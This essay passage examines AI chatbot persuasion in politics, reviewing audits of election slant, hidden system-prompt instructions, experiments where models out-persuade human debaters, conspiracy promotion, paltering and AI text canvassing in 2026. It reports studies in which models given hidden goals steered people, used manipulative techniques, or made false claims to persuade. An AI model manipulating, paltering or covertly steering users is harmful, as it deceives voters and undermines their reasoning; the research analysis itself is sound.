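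Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot tells people, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo published a simpler audit that asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and demanded one name. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok named the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the audit used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

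The audit found a strong slant in both models but could not establish where it came from. Grok's searches often turned up conservative sources, including a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), so the search results evidently affected its answers. The researchers also found extra instructions, hidden from users, in some Grok requests. Training, search results and hidden instructions can all produce the same slant, but only hidden instructions are good evidence that somebody meant to influence voters.

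Publishing system prompts would help separate these causes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight leading companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the prompts of their main chatbots. Even then, outsiders depend on the company to publish everything. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for the July outburst did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. A company can also change the model without changing the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Grok still avoided naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although in February xAI had removed the instruction to do so.

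Auditors also need to know what to ask about. In the UBI experiment, the chatbot argued for the policy with some people and against it with others, so someone who pooled all its conversations might have noticed only that UBI came up slightly more often than expected. An auditor who suspected that the chatbot was steering people on UBI could have confirmed it in an afternoon by posing first as a supporter and then as an opponent. A provider that wanted one side to win would be easier to catch, since its chatbot would favor that side with everyone.

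### Whether the danger is overstated

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people to talk about politics. This is convincing for the kind of persuasion they tested, which they made easier than usual by choosing an issue on which people are open to changing their minds, paying for ten conversations a week and steering users towards economics. They expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

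The researchers acknowledge that other features of the experiment could have limited the effect. They tested one issue and one deliberately restrained prompt, and they did not train the model to be persuasive or feed it biased sources. The result is a fair estimate of what a cautious company could achieve with a paragraph of instructions. A determined company could do more, especially by slanting its model's answers to people who raise a political subject themselves. The social media pilot was closer to that situation than the main experiment was.

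How often people do this depends on what counts as political. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. Only 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. But 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. A company that wanted to move its users gradually to the left or right could use all of those conversations, though that would also give auditors more chances to catch it.

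The argument from scale also holds for small effects, since a shift of one percentage point is twice the one assumed for the statewide library campaign. The one-point estimate is the middle of a range that includes zero, survey experiments may well exaggerate the effect on each person, and people may not vote as they answer surveys. But a few companies reach an enormous number of people, and Velez and colleagues concede that effects of this size could matter in a close election. The provider would have spent almost nothing to produce them.

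Hidden instructions may matter more when people ask for work instead of conversation. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, discusses an Anthropic study in which experts working with an AI agent followed its hidden bias 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The task was fairly unimportant and had little to do with anyone's values, so the figure may not apply to political decisions. But the experts were already relying on the agent for the task it was slanting, so it didn't need a separate opportunity to influence them.

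### Attention and opportunity

Two essays from the autumn of 2026 argue that persuasion is limited less by skill than by reach. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which counts both the cost of getting a message to voters and the chance that they accept it. It estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is useful but much smaller than one might expect from software that can talk to thousands of people at once, because a campaign still has to pay to reach them.

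Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and finds no sign that AI persuasion works outside studies. He calls persuasion in studies "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have already agreed to pay attention. His evidence includes the 2026 midterms, in which Republican groups paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect whether a party beats its polls. The experiment by Velez and colleagues, published eight days after his essay, is much stronger evidence for his view.

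Reach isn't the only limit on hidden persuasion, because the hidden remarks had little effect even on the people who read them. A campaign has to get strangers to listen, whereas a provider already has its users' attention but needs them to talk about the right subject. The provider can influence what they talk about. Velez and colleagues estimate that, without the news story and the suggested questions on the home page, their chatbot would have needed another 11 weeks to reach as many people.

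## Chatbots that out-argue expert human persuaders

The open conversations about basic income used argument, and they shifted people's views about ten times as much as the hidden remarks did. This makes it hard to call effective AI persuasion manipulative, because rational persuasion is by definition not manipulation. If a chatbot persuades Tonya to support the library tax by telling her about opening hours, building costs and children's reading scores, it seems to have done only what Irving did when he showed her the council's figures.

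Irving gave her two figures, though, and she checked them. A chatbot can give her several dozen in fifteen minutes, all supporting the same side, and she won't have time to find out which are false.

### Winning votes with evidence

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested chatbots as campaigners in three national elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge people's views. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

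Cornell University's press release, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2025), reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later.

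The chatbots seem to have persuaded people largely by giving facts. In Canada, the ordinary chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but a version that had to avoid facts and evidence raised it by only 2.5. Lin and colleagues did not find a clear difference in stated votes for the other Canadian candidate or the two Polish ones, although according to the press release, chatbots without facts were far less persuasive overall. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, also suggests that facts matter. It compared eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory, and only preventing the model from giving any counterevidence undermined the effect.

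One of the referees who reviewed the election experiments for *Nature* asked whether readers might find polite and mostly accurate chatbots "mildly reassuring". The referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that voters also get their information from cable television, social media and ill-informed friends.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* on the same day, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. It is the study with 76,977 participants that Bengio and colleagues tabulated. British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Each model got one of eight instructions at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3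 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values shifted it by less than 8.3 points. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

The same study found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a single generic one, but it was much smaller.

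### AI against debaters and canvassers

These experiments did not show whether a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy, then discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with either a human or an AI model, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

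The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader and tried to give the better ones every chance:

- Ordinary people: 132 members of an online survey panel.
- Tournament winners: the best 87 of 1,154 panel members who had competed over four rounds to change people's minds.
- Elite debaters: 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.
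- Professional canvassers: 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

The tournament winners, debaters and canvassers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
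| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Even the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments scored an estimated 4 points below the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved someone, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, and the gap between them and the AI shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters' own improvement of 1 point could be due to chance. Both gap figures compare the debaters with the AI in the same experiment,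 whereas the 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average across three experiments.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21. The amounts are small, but they answer the objection that people only said they had changed their minds.

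Some features of the set-up favoured the AI. The conversations took place in writing, between strangers, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. Irving might persuade Tonya better in person than any chatbot could, because she has known him for years.

### Ten months later

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so its results are a little less certain than the main ones.

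An effect of 1.9 points is nearly four times the one assumed for the statewide library campaign, so it could still matter to an election if it carried over to votes. A campaign would not usually need the effect to last ten months, because it could start its conversations in the last week before the vote. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. It is not known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

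The effect of persuasion can fade even when the persuasion was rational. People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and someone who changes her mind back may have since heard a good counterargument.

### Claim density

The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The second experiment therefore added an AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and keep its replies to about 55 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead).

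Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) attribute the AI's usual lead to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed-down AI about 12. Claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Once the analysis controlled for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. Similarly, in the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

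This explanation is probably incomplete. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies a total of about five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. So each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they picked better ones. The restriction also affected more than facts. People rated the slowed-down AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, though these ratings fell only about half as much.

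### Persuasive claims and accurate claims

Listeners in the 2026 experiments did not seem to notice false claims and discount them. If they had, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total number of claims, but it accounted for 75 per cent of the variation and the total for 89 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

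Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, using an AI fact-checker that agreed closely with professionals. But changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o had to argue with facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

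The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the number of claims a model makes. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both 2025 papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He suspects that a model pushed to produce more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing false ones.

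In all three countries, Lin and colleagues' chatbots also made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-leaning candidate than for the left-leaning one, although the researchers had told them all to stay factual. A campaign using such a chatbot could mislead voters without meaning to and without any voter noticing.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Political issues usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, so they are a weak test of whether AI can persuade people of false claims. In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

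In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safety training removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theories almost as readily and almost as effectively, raising belief by 11.9 points. It lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against them. One participant went from 49 to 99 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After a second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, the participant was 10 per cent sure.

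Corrections of this kind also worked well on average, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In ordinary life, though, no one arranges for people to be corrected a minute later.

The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model's power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them hardly changed, at 11.0. There were two reasons for this:

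- In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the model failed to do so. It often began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14 points.
- When it did argue for the theory, its arguments were weaker. They had 64 per cent of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had achieved.

False claims fell from 23 per cent to 6 per cent of those the model made in support of the theories, so it could evidently tell many of its true claims from its false ones when instructed to. Noggle's version of the trickery account is hard to apply if a language model doesn't take anything to be true, but a model that drops most of its false claims on request is more like a liar than like someone who has made an honest mistake.

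Providers can build in a similar restraint. In the fourth experiment, four newer models were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theories and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

With the accuracy instruction, belief still rose by an average of 4.6 points. Some of that rise came from remaining errors, but conversations with the most accurate claims also raised belief. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. Suppose a chatbot is trying to strengthen Tonya's suspicions about the library. It tells her that the mayor owns land in the town, that land prices near the site rose last spring, and that two councillors left the meeting before the vote. All three statements might be true. But if it leaves out that the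 mayor's land is five miles away, that prices rose everywhere, and that the councillors left to catch a train, she may conclude that somebody is taking bribes.

### Google DeepMind's test for harmful manipulation

Unlike these experiments, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* set out to measure manipulation itself. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) conducted the study for Google DeepMind, which has used the method to test a model under its own safety framework. They define manipulation as influencing a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" someone's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

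The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques with one group and not to deceive the other. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants then stated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

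Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative techniques, from its efficacy, or how much people change. They measured propensity in the policy conversations by having another model look for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. Yet the two versions changed people's beliefs and actions to much the same extent in these conversations. In the other two subjects, the manipulative instructions made a difference on only one or two measures.

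Conversations with more appeals to guilt or fear were also less likely to change people's minds, while those in which the model disparaged another group were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model might have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, as Irving did with Tonya. The model did best on investments and worst on supplements, and Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones on nearly every measure.

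The separation is useful because it avoids inferring manipulation from success. Akbulut and colleagues call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts people who changed their minds in response to a good argument. But the list of techniques has a gap. A chatbot that gave Tonya 37 accurate claims in favour of the tax and omitted everything against it could score zero on all eight.

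### Whether too many true claims can bypass reason

Suppose the library committee's chatbot does that, each of the 37 claims is true and relevant, and Tonya changes her mind.

This could be called manipulation because she had no chance to assess what she read. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking all 37 would take 74 minutes, and the conversation lasted 14. By the time she has thought of an objection to one claim, another 300 words have appeared. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) accept that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think critically than the humans' short, slow ones did. If she was persuaded by how many reasons there seemed to be, rather than by any of the reasons themselves, the chatbot exploited a mental shortcut. Under Google DeepMind's definition, that is manipulation if somebody intended it.

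Tonya, however, controls the pace. She can stop reading, ask about one claim at a time, or close the window. A textbook author doesn't manipulate students by making far more claims than they could check. If it were manipulative to present more facts than listeners could verify on the spot, most teaching would be manipulative, and so would a long talk with a well-informed friend. Tonya may also learn more about the library from the chatbot. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford calls language models' persuasiveness "a good thing".

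The disagreement turns on why additional claims persuade people. The 2026 team mention three possibilities, which their data cannot tell apart:

1. Each claim adds a little weight to the case.
2. A longer list is more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener.
3. People take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

If either of the first two is right, Tonya is responding to reasons, and the chatbot has just found more of them than Irving could. Only the third involves a shortcut. Researchers could test for it by padding a conversation with true but trivial claims. If thirty trivial claims persuaded people as well as thirty weighty ones, that would be strong evidence that people were counting the claims instead of thinking about them. Letting people read the same claims at their own speed would show how much pace matters.

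At the follow-up, 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 per cent of the human persuaders'. Attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had worked mainly by overwhelming people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' did. The human figure is so uncertain that the comparison proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that AI persuasion is unusually shallow.

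Judging a case by the number of facts offered for it is a reasonable shortcut when the speaker is human. Somebody who can produce a dozen facts in favour of a tax has probably studied it, and people with a weak case usually run out of things to say. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, which can produce dozens of claims for almost any position within seconds. GPT-4o was about equally good at raising and lowering belief in the same kinds of conspiracy theory. Because a model can write a long list for either side, the length of its list is very weak evidence that its side is right, though the individual claims may still be good evidence.

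A large volume of true claims isn't manipulative in itself. If Tonya knows that the chatbot works for the library committee, she can treat it as a juror treats a lawyer, expecting a one-sided case and asking what the other side would say. The influence becomes manipulative when she has reason to think the claims are a fair sample of the evidence and they aren't. She would then have a false belief about the balance of evidence, and this is manipulation on the trickery account even though nobody told her anything false. It is more likely to happen with a general assistant that she uses every day than with a chatbot that carries a campaign's logo.

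Merton's test leads to a similar conclusion, since he objected to appeals that take the place of relevant facts. He had emotional appeals in mind, but a selection of facts can also displace other relevant facts. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the better argument can win in a democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Thirty-seven claims about one position do not meet that condition, even if they are all accurate.

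### Open persuasion and hidden falsehoods

The hidden-influence account is hard to apply to these cases because little was hidden. The American voters knew that they were talking to an AI that was meant to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Openness can greatly reduce other kinds of influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. When the interface pointed out the chatbot's emotional tactics and hidden incentives as they occurred, people's beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards that aim.

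The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the contrast makes sense. An appeal to vanity loses much of its force once someone points it out, whereas a fact about building costs is just as relevant when it comes from an advocate. That is a reason to consider persuasion by facts more respectable. It also means a label saying "this chatbot is trying to persuade you" will not protect people from false claims, because they still can't tell which claims are false.

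### Indifference to truth

Overwhelming people is a different fault from not caring whether one's claims are true. A keen librarian might exhaust Tonya with facts that he has checked and thinks she should know. A campaign might send her one short sentence because it tested well, without anyone checking whether it was true. The librarian is tiresome, but unlike the campaign, he has treated her as someone who can weigh evidence.

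Software can have the second fault even if nobody decides to be careless. In one part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how far a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect without checking whether it was true. This method made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points.

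By Klenk's account, this way of choosing replies is wrong, as the library campaign's was, but it doesn't follow that the system manipulated everyone who used it. A user has little to complain about if the twelve claims she received were all accurate and relevant, but she does if four of them were invented, which she is unlikely ever to discover.

Indifference to truth also differs from the indifference to reasons that Klenk describes, as paltering shows. Under the accuracy instruction, the model had to make only true claims. It still picked them to support a theory that was almost certainly false, so it was not trying to show people what reasons they had. Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion. A fact-checker who checks a conversation claim by claim can find false claims but will miss a false conclusion drawn from true ones.

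If listeners cannot tell true claims from false ones, accuracy depends on the people who build and deploy the system, as Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) conclude. It has been public knowledge since 2025 that training and instructing a model to persuade can make it less accurate, so a company that does this without checking the model's claims is reckless enough to count as a manipulator on Baron's view. Instructing a model to be accurate takes almost no effort, and in the conspiracy experiments it did not detectably weaken the arguments against false theories.

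Control over what a model will argue is also a form of power. Few people will mind that GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories, but a provider could just as easily make its model argue badly for one party's tax policy, or refuse to argue for it at all. Even if every claim the model made were true and rival campaigns had equal access to it, one side would have the better advocate. A rule requiring accuracy would not prevent this. Requiring a persuasive chatbot to volunteer the best evidence against its own side might reduce both this problem and paltering, while making the chatbot less persuasive by an amount these experiments did not measure.

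## AI text canvassing in the 2026 US midterm elections

In 2026 a growing number of American campaigns used chatbots to text voters. Each voter who wrote back got a private conversation that no other voter saw, which makes it unclear who the audience was. The researchers who measured claim density could do so because they had kept every conversation. When a campaign runs the chatbot, the campaign and its supplier have that full set.

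### How campaigns used the chatbots

American campaigns already sent billions of texts each election cycle, as Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note, and volunteers on texting platforms held two-way conversations with voters. An AI system can take the volunteers' place. AI had already done this by telephone in 2023, when Shamaine Daniels became the first candidate to use a conversational AI robocaller, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*.

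Convos is one of the companies selling this service. It builds a chatbot to answer voters' replies, using the candidate's biography, policies and events supplied by the campaign, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Deseret News (2026) reports that campaigns also supply past remarks and favourite talking points. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns also instruct the chatbots in how to engage voters, and that some of the chatbots try to change voters' minds. A Republican strategist says in Javaid (2026), *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text and the AI responds when the voter replies. Some companies train the chatbot to sound like the candidate.

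The best-documented case came before the midterms, in Wisconsin's April supreme court election. A group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and that over 10,000 of them, about one in 110, replied.

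Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. Both figures can be right only if the company texted many people several times or does not count every reply as a conversation. It said 10 to 20 per cent of those who responded exchanged ten texts or more.

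The chatbots also collect information. Convos tells campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, which they can use to decide what to say next. In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Convos co-founder Andrew Missey advises campaigns to build some rapport before asking a voter to donate or volunteer, because the request then feels like a natural next step. Merton would have recognised the method from the salesmen of the 1940s, who took a personal interest in people to sell them things. Such interest is less likely to deceive a voter who knows she is texting a machine.

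Whether a voter knows she is texting with an AI depends on the campaign and the state. The Wisconsin text read, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Convos encourages its clients to disclose that they use AI, but did not require it when Campaigns & Elections described its service. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose it in the first message.

Companies and campaigns gave reporters counts of texts and replies, which do not measure the effect on votes. The chatbot is very unlikely to explain Taylor's easy win. The Canadian chatbot raised its candidate's share of stated votes by 7.2 percentage points. At that rate, the 10,000 conversations would have produced about 720 votes. This estimate leaves out any effect of the opening text on the million people who did not reply.

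### Four possible audiences

The audience for the Wisconsin texts could be any of these:

1. The individual, such as one woman in Green Bay who replied and asked about abortion.
2. The targeted segment, here the voters whom the group had labelled undecided.
3. Everyone the system could contact, including people who never replied and people on lists that the group had not yet used. What matters here is what the chatbot would have said to each of them if they had asked.
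4. The public whose decision is affected. Everybody in Wisconsin has to live with the court's rulings for the next ten years, including people without a phone.

Critics of Kate Smith's broadcast could use the same transcript for every audience. With a chatbot, all audiences share only the underlying materials and instructions, which lead it to send different messages to people who mention their children and people who mention their pensions.

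### One surplus, promised twice

Suppose Dana Holt is running for governor of a state with a $300 million budget surplus. In March she gave a speech about spending the surplus on free childcare. In June she proposed on her website to return it to homeowners as a property tax rebate. Either plan would use all the money. Her campaign loads both plans into a chatbot and instructs it to find out what each voter cares about and explain how Holt would help.

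Holt's chatbot has 20,000 conversations. It tells a thousand parents who ask about nursery costs that she will use the surplus to make childcare free, and a thousand retired homeowners who ask about their tax bills that she will use it to send them a rebate. Nobody on her staff decided to promise the same money twice, but they gave the chatbot her past remarks, and a politician's remarks are not always consistent.

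Someone who read one parent's conversation would find nothing wrong with it, because she asked a sensible question and got an answer that matched a real speech. Comparing the messages sent to different parents wouldn't reveal a problem either, since those messages agree. The problem appears only when someone adds up what the chatbot told everybody and finds that Holt has promised $600 million out of $300 million. The public also lost the chance to debate the spending. Holt's opponents and the press never got to ask which promise she meant to keep, and people with neither children nor a house never got to argue for spending the money on something else.

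Holt wronged at least some voters individually, as well as the public. If she means to fund childcare, the retired homeowners have a false belief about what they are voting for. If she has not decided, both groups have a false belief, because each thinks she has. Under the objective version of the trickery account, at least, the chatbot's influence on these voters was manipulative, because that version does not depend on what the influencer believed. The voters cannot see the conversations that contain the evidence of this manipulation.

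Now suppose that no homeowner asks about tax, so the chatbot promises the surplus only to parents and never contradicts itself. Its answer is still poor evidence of what Holt will do, because it would have promised the same money to any homeowner who asked. If she does fund childcare, the answer will have been right only by luck. To know how far to trust it, parents would need to know what the chatbot would have told other people, so the third audience matters even when most of its members stay silent.

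Some faults can seriously harm an individual while barely affecting the public. If a chatbot gives one man the wrong closing time for his polling station, he may lose his vote, but the election result will almost certainly be the same. A regulator who looked only for effects on elections would miss this harm.

Different complaints therefore have to be judged at different levels. Whether the man was misled depends on what he read and already knew, while the honesty of a promise depends on what the same campaign was prepared to promise others. Whether an election gave voters a fair chance to examine a candidate has to be judged for the public as a whole, and the answer can be no even if every message was accurate.

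### What tailoring conceals

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar describe what is wrong with tailored messages in a way that fits Holt's campaign. Their argument has three steps:

1. Persuasion can be morally problematic, whether or not one calls it manipulation, when it conceals a fact that might make it less effective if people knew it.
2. Someone who learned that an advertiser was pitching the same product quite differently to somebody else might resist, especially if the two pitches conflicted.
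3. Tailoring conceals that fact, so it is to that extent problematic.

They don't rate this as a very serious wrong, and they doubt that it separates online advertising sharply from other kinds.

The first step covers too much, as a strict reading of Merton's test did, because almost every persuader leaves out something that would weaken the case. A canvasser who finds the candidate dull, for example, does not volunteer that. A natural limit is to count only concealed facts that bear on whether the listener should believe what she is told. This would include the fact that another voter heard the same $300 million promised for something else, but not the fact that another voter heard about schools before taxes.

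The second step also depends on what a voter learns. She might learn that her message was tailored, or she might learn what the other messages said. Learning about the tailoring may change little, since Carrella and colleagues found that warnings of this kind did not remove the advantage of personality-matched advertisements. A parent who reads "this reply was personalised for you" learns nothing about Holt's budget, but if she sees the homeowners' version, she knows that one of the two promises will be broken. Benn and Lazar's argument is strongest when voters learn what the other messages said, but most labels would disclose only the tailoring.

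### Human canvassers adapt too

People who have canvassed for a candidate may object that human volunteers do this too. They listen, then talk about schools to parents and about taxes to pensioners. Volunteers aren't expected to recite the whole manifesto on every doorstep, and a voter who asked about nurseries would be annoyed to hear about property tax. Tom Carroll, chief executive of Convos, calls the product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had".

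The objection is right about tailoring itself. Choosing which facts to mention based on what a person asks respects her reasons, and a chatbot can do this as innocently as a volunteer. But chatbots and volunteers differ in what happens when the tailoring goes wrong.

A volunteer who promised the surplus to a parent at one house and to a homeowner next door would notice the contradiction. She might ask the office which promise was true, refuse to go on, or tell a reporter. A campaign that wants 200 volunteers to contradict one another has to rely on all of them keeping quiet. The chatbot can contradict itself a thousand times without anyone knowing. It also works fast. In less than three weeks, the Wisconsin chatbot held about as many conversations as a typical canvasser in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had held in a career.

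Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, suggest that conversations with human canvassers work partly because people can, at least in principle, hold canvassers socially accountable for what they say. A volunteer who lives nearby, for example, may meet the voter again after the election. In Wisconsin, it was unclear which organisation voters could hold accountable for the chatbot's answers. Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it could not control what outside groups did.

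Private political talk has often become public because one listener objected to it. In 2012 someone at a private fundraiser recorded Mitt Romney dismissing 47 per cent of voters, and the recording damaged his presidential campaign. A voter can take a screenshot of a text just as easily, and someone shared the Wisconsin message with reporters. But Romney's remarks were damaging on their own, while a screenshot of Holt's promise to a parent looks like ordinary campaigning until someone compares it with Holt's promise to a homeowner.

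Chatbots are easier to supervise than human volunteers in one respect. Two hundred volunteers will improvise, exaggerate and forget, and the campaign won't know exactly what they said. A text system can keep every word, so the campaign could find and correct contradictions within a day if it chose to.

### Consumer law and an audience of one

Consumer law has long dealt with the question of whose understanding counts when one message reaches many people, and its method for answering that question is the most developed one available. But it applies to businesses selling things, not to candidates seeking votes, and in the United States the constitutional protection of political speech would make it hard to extend.

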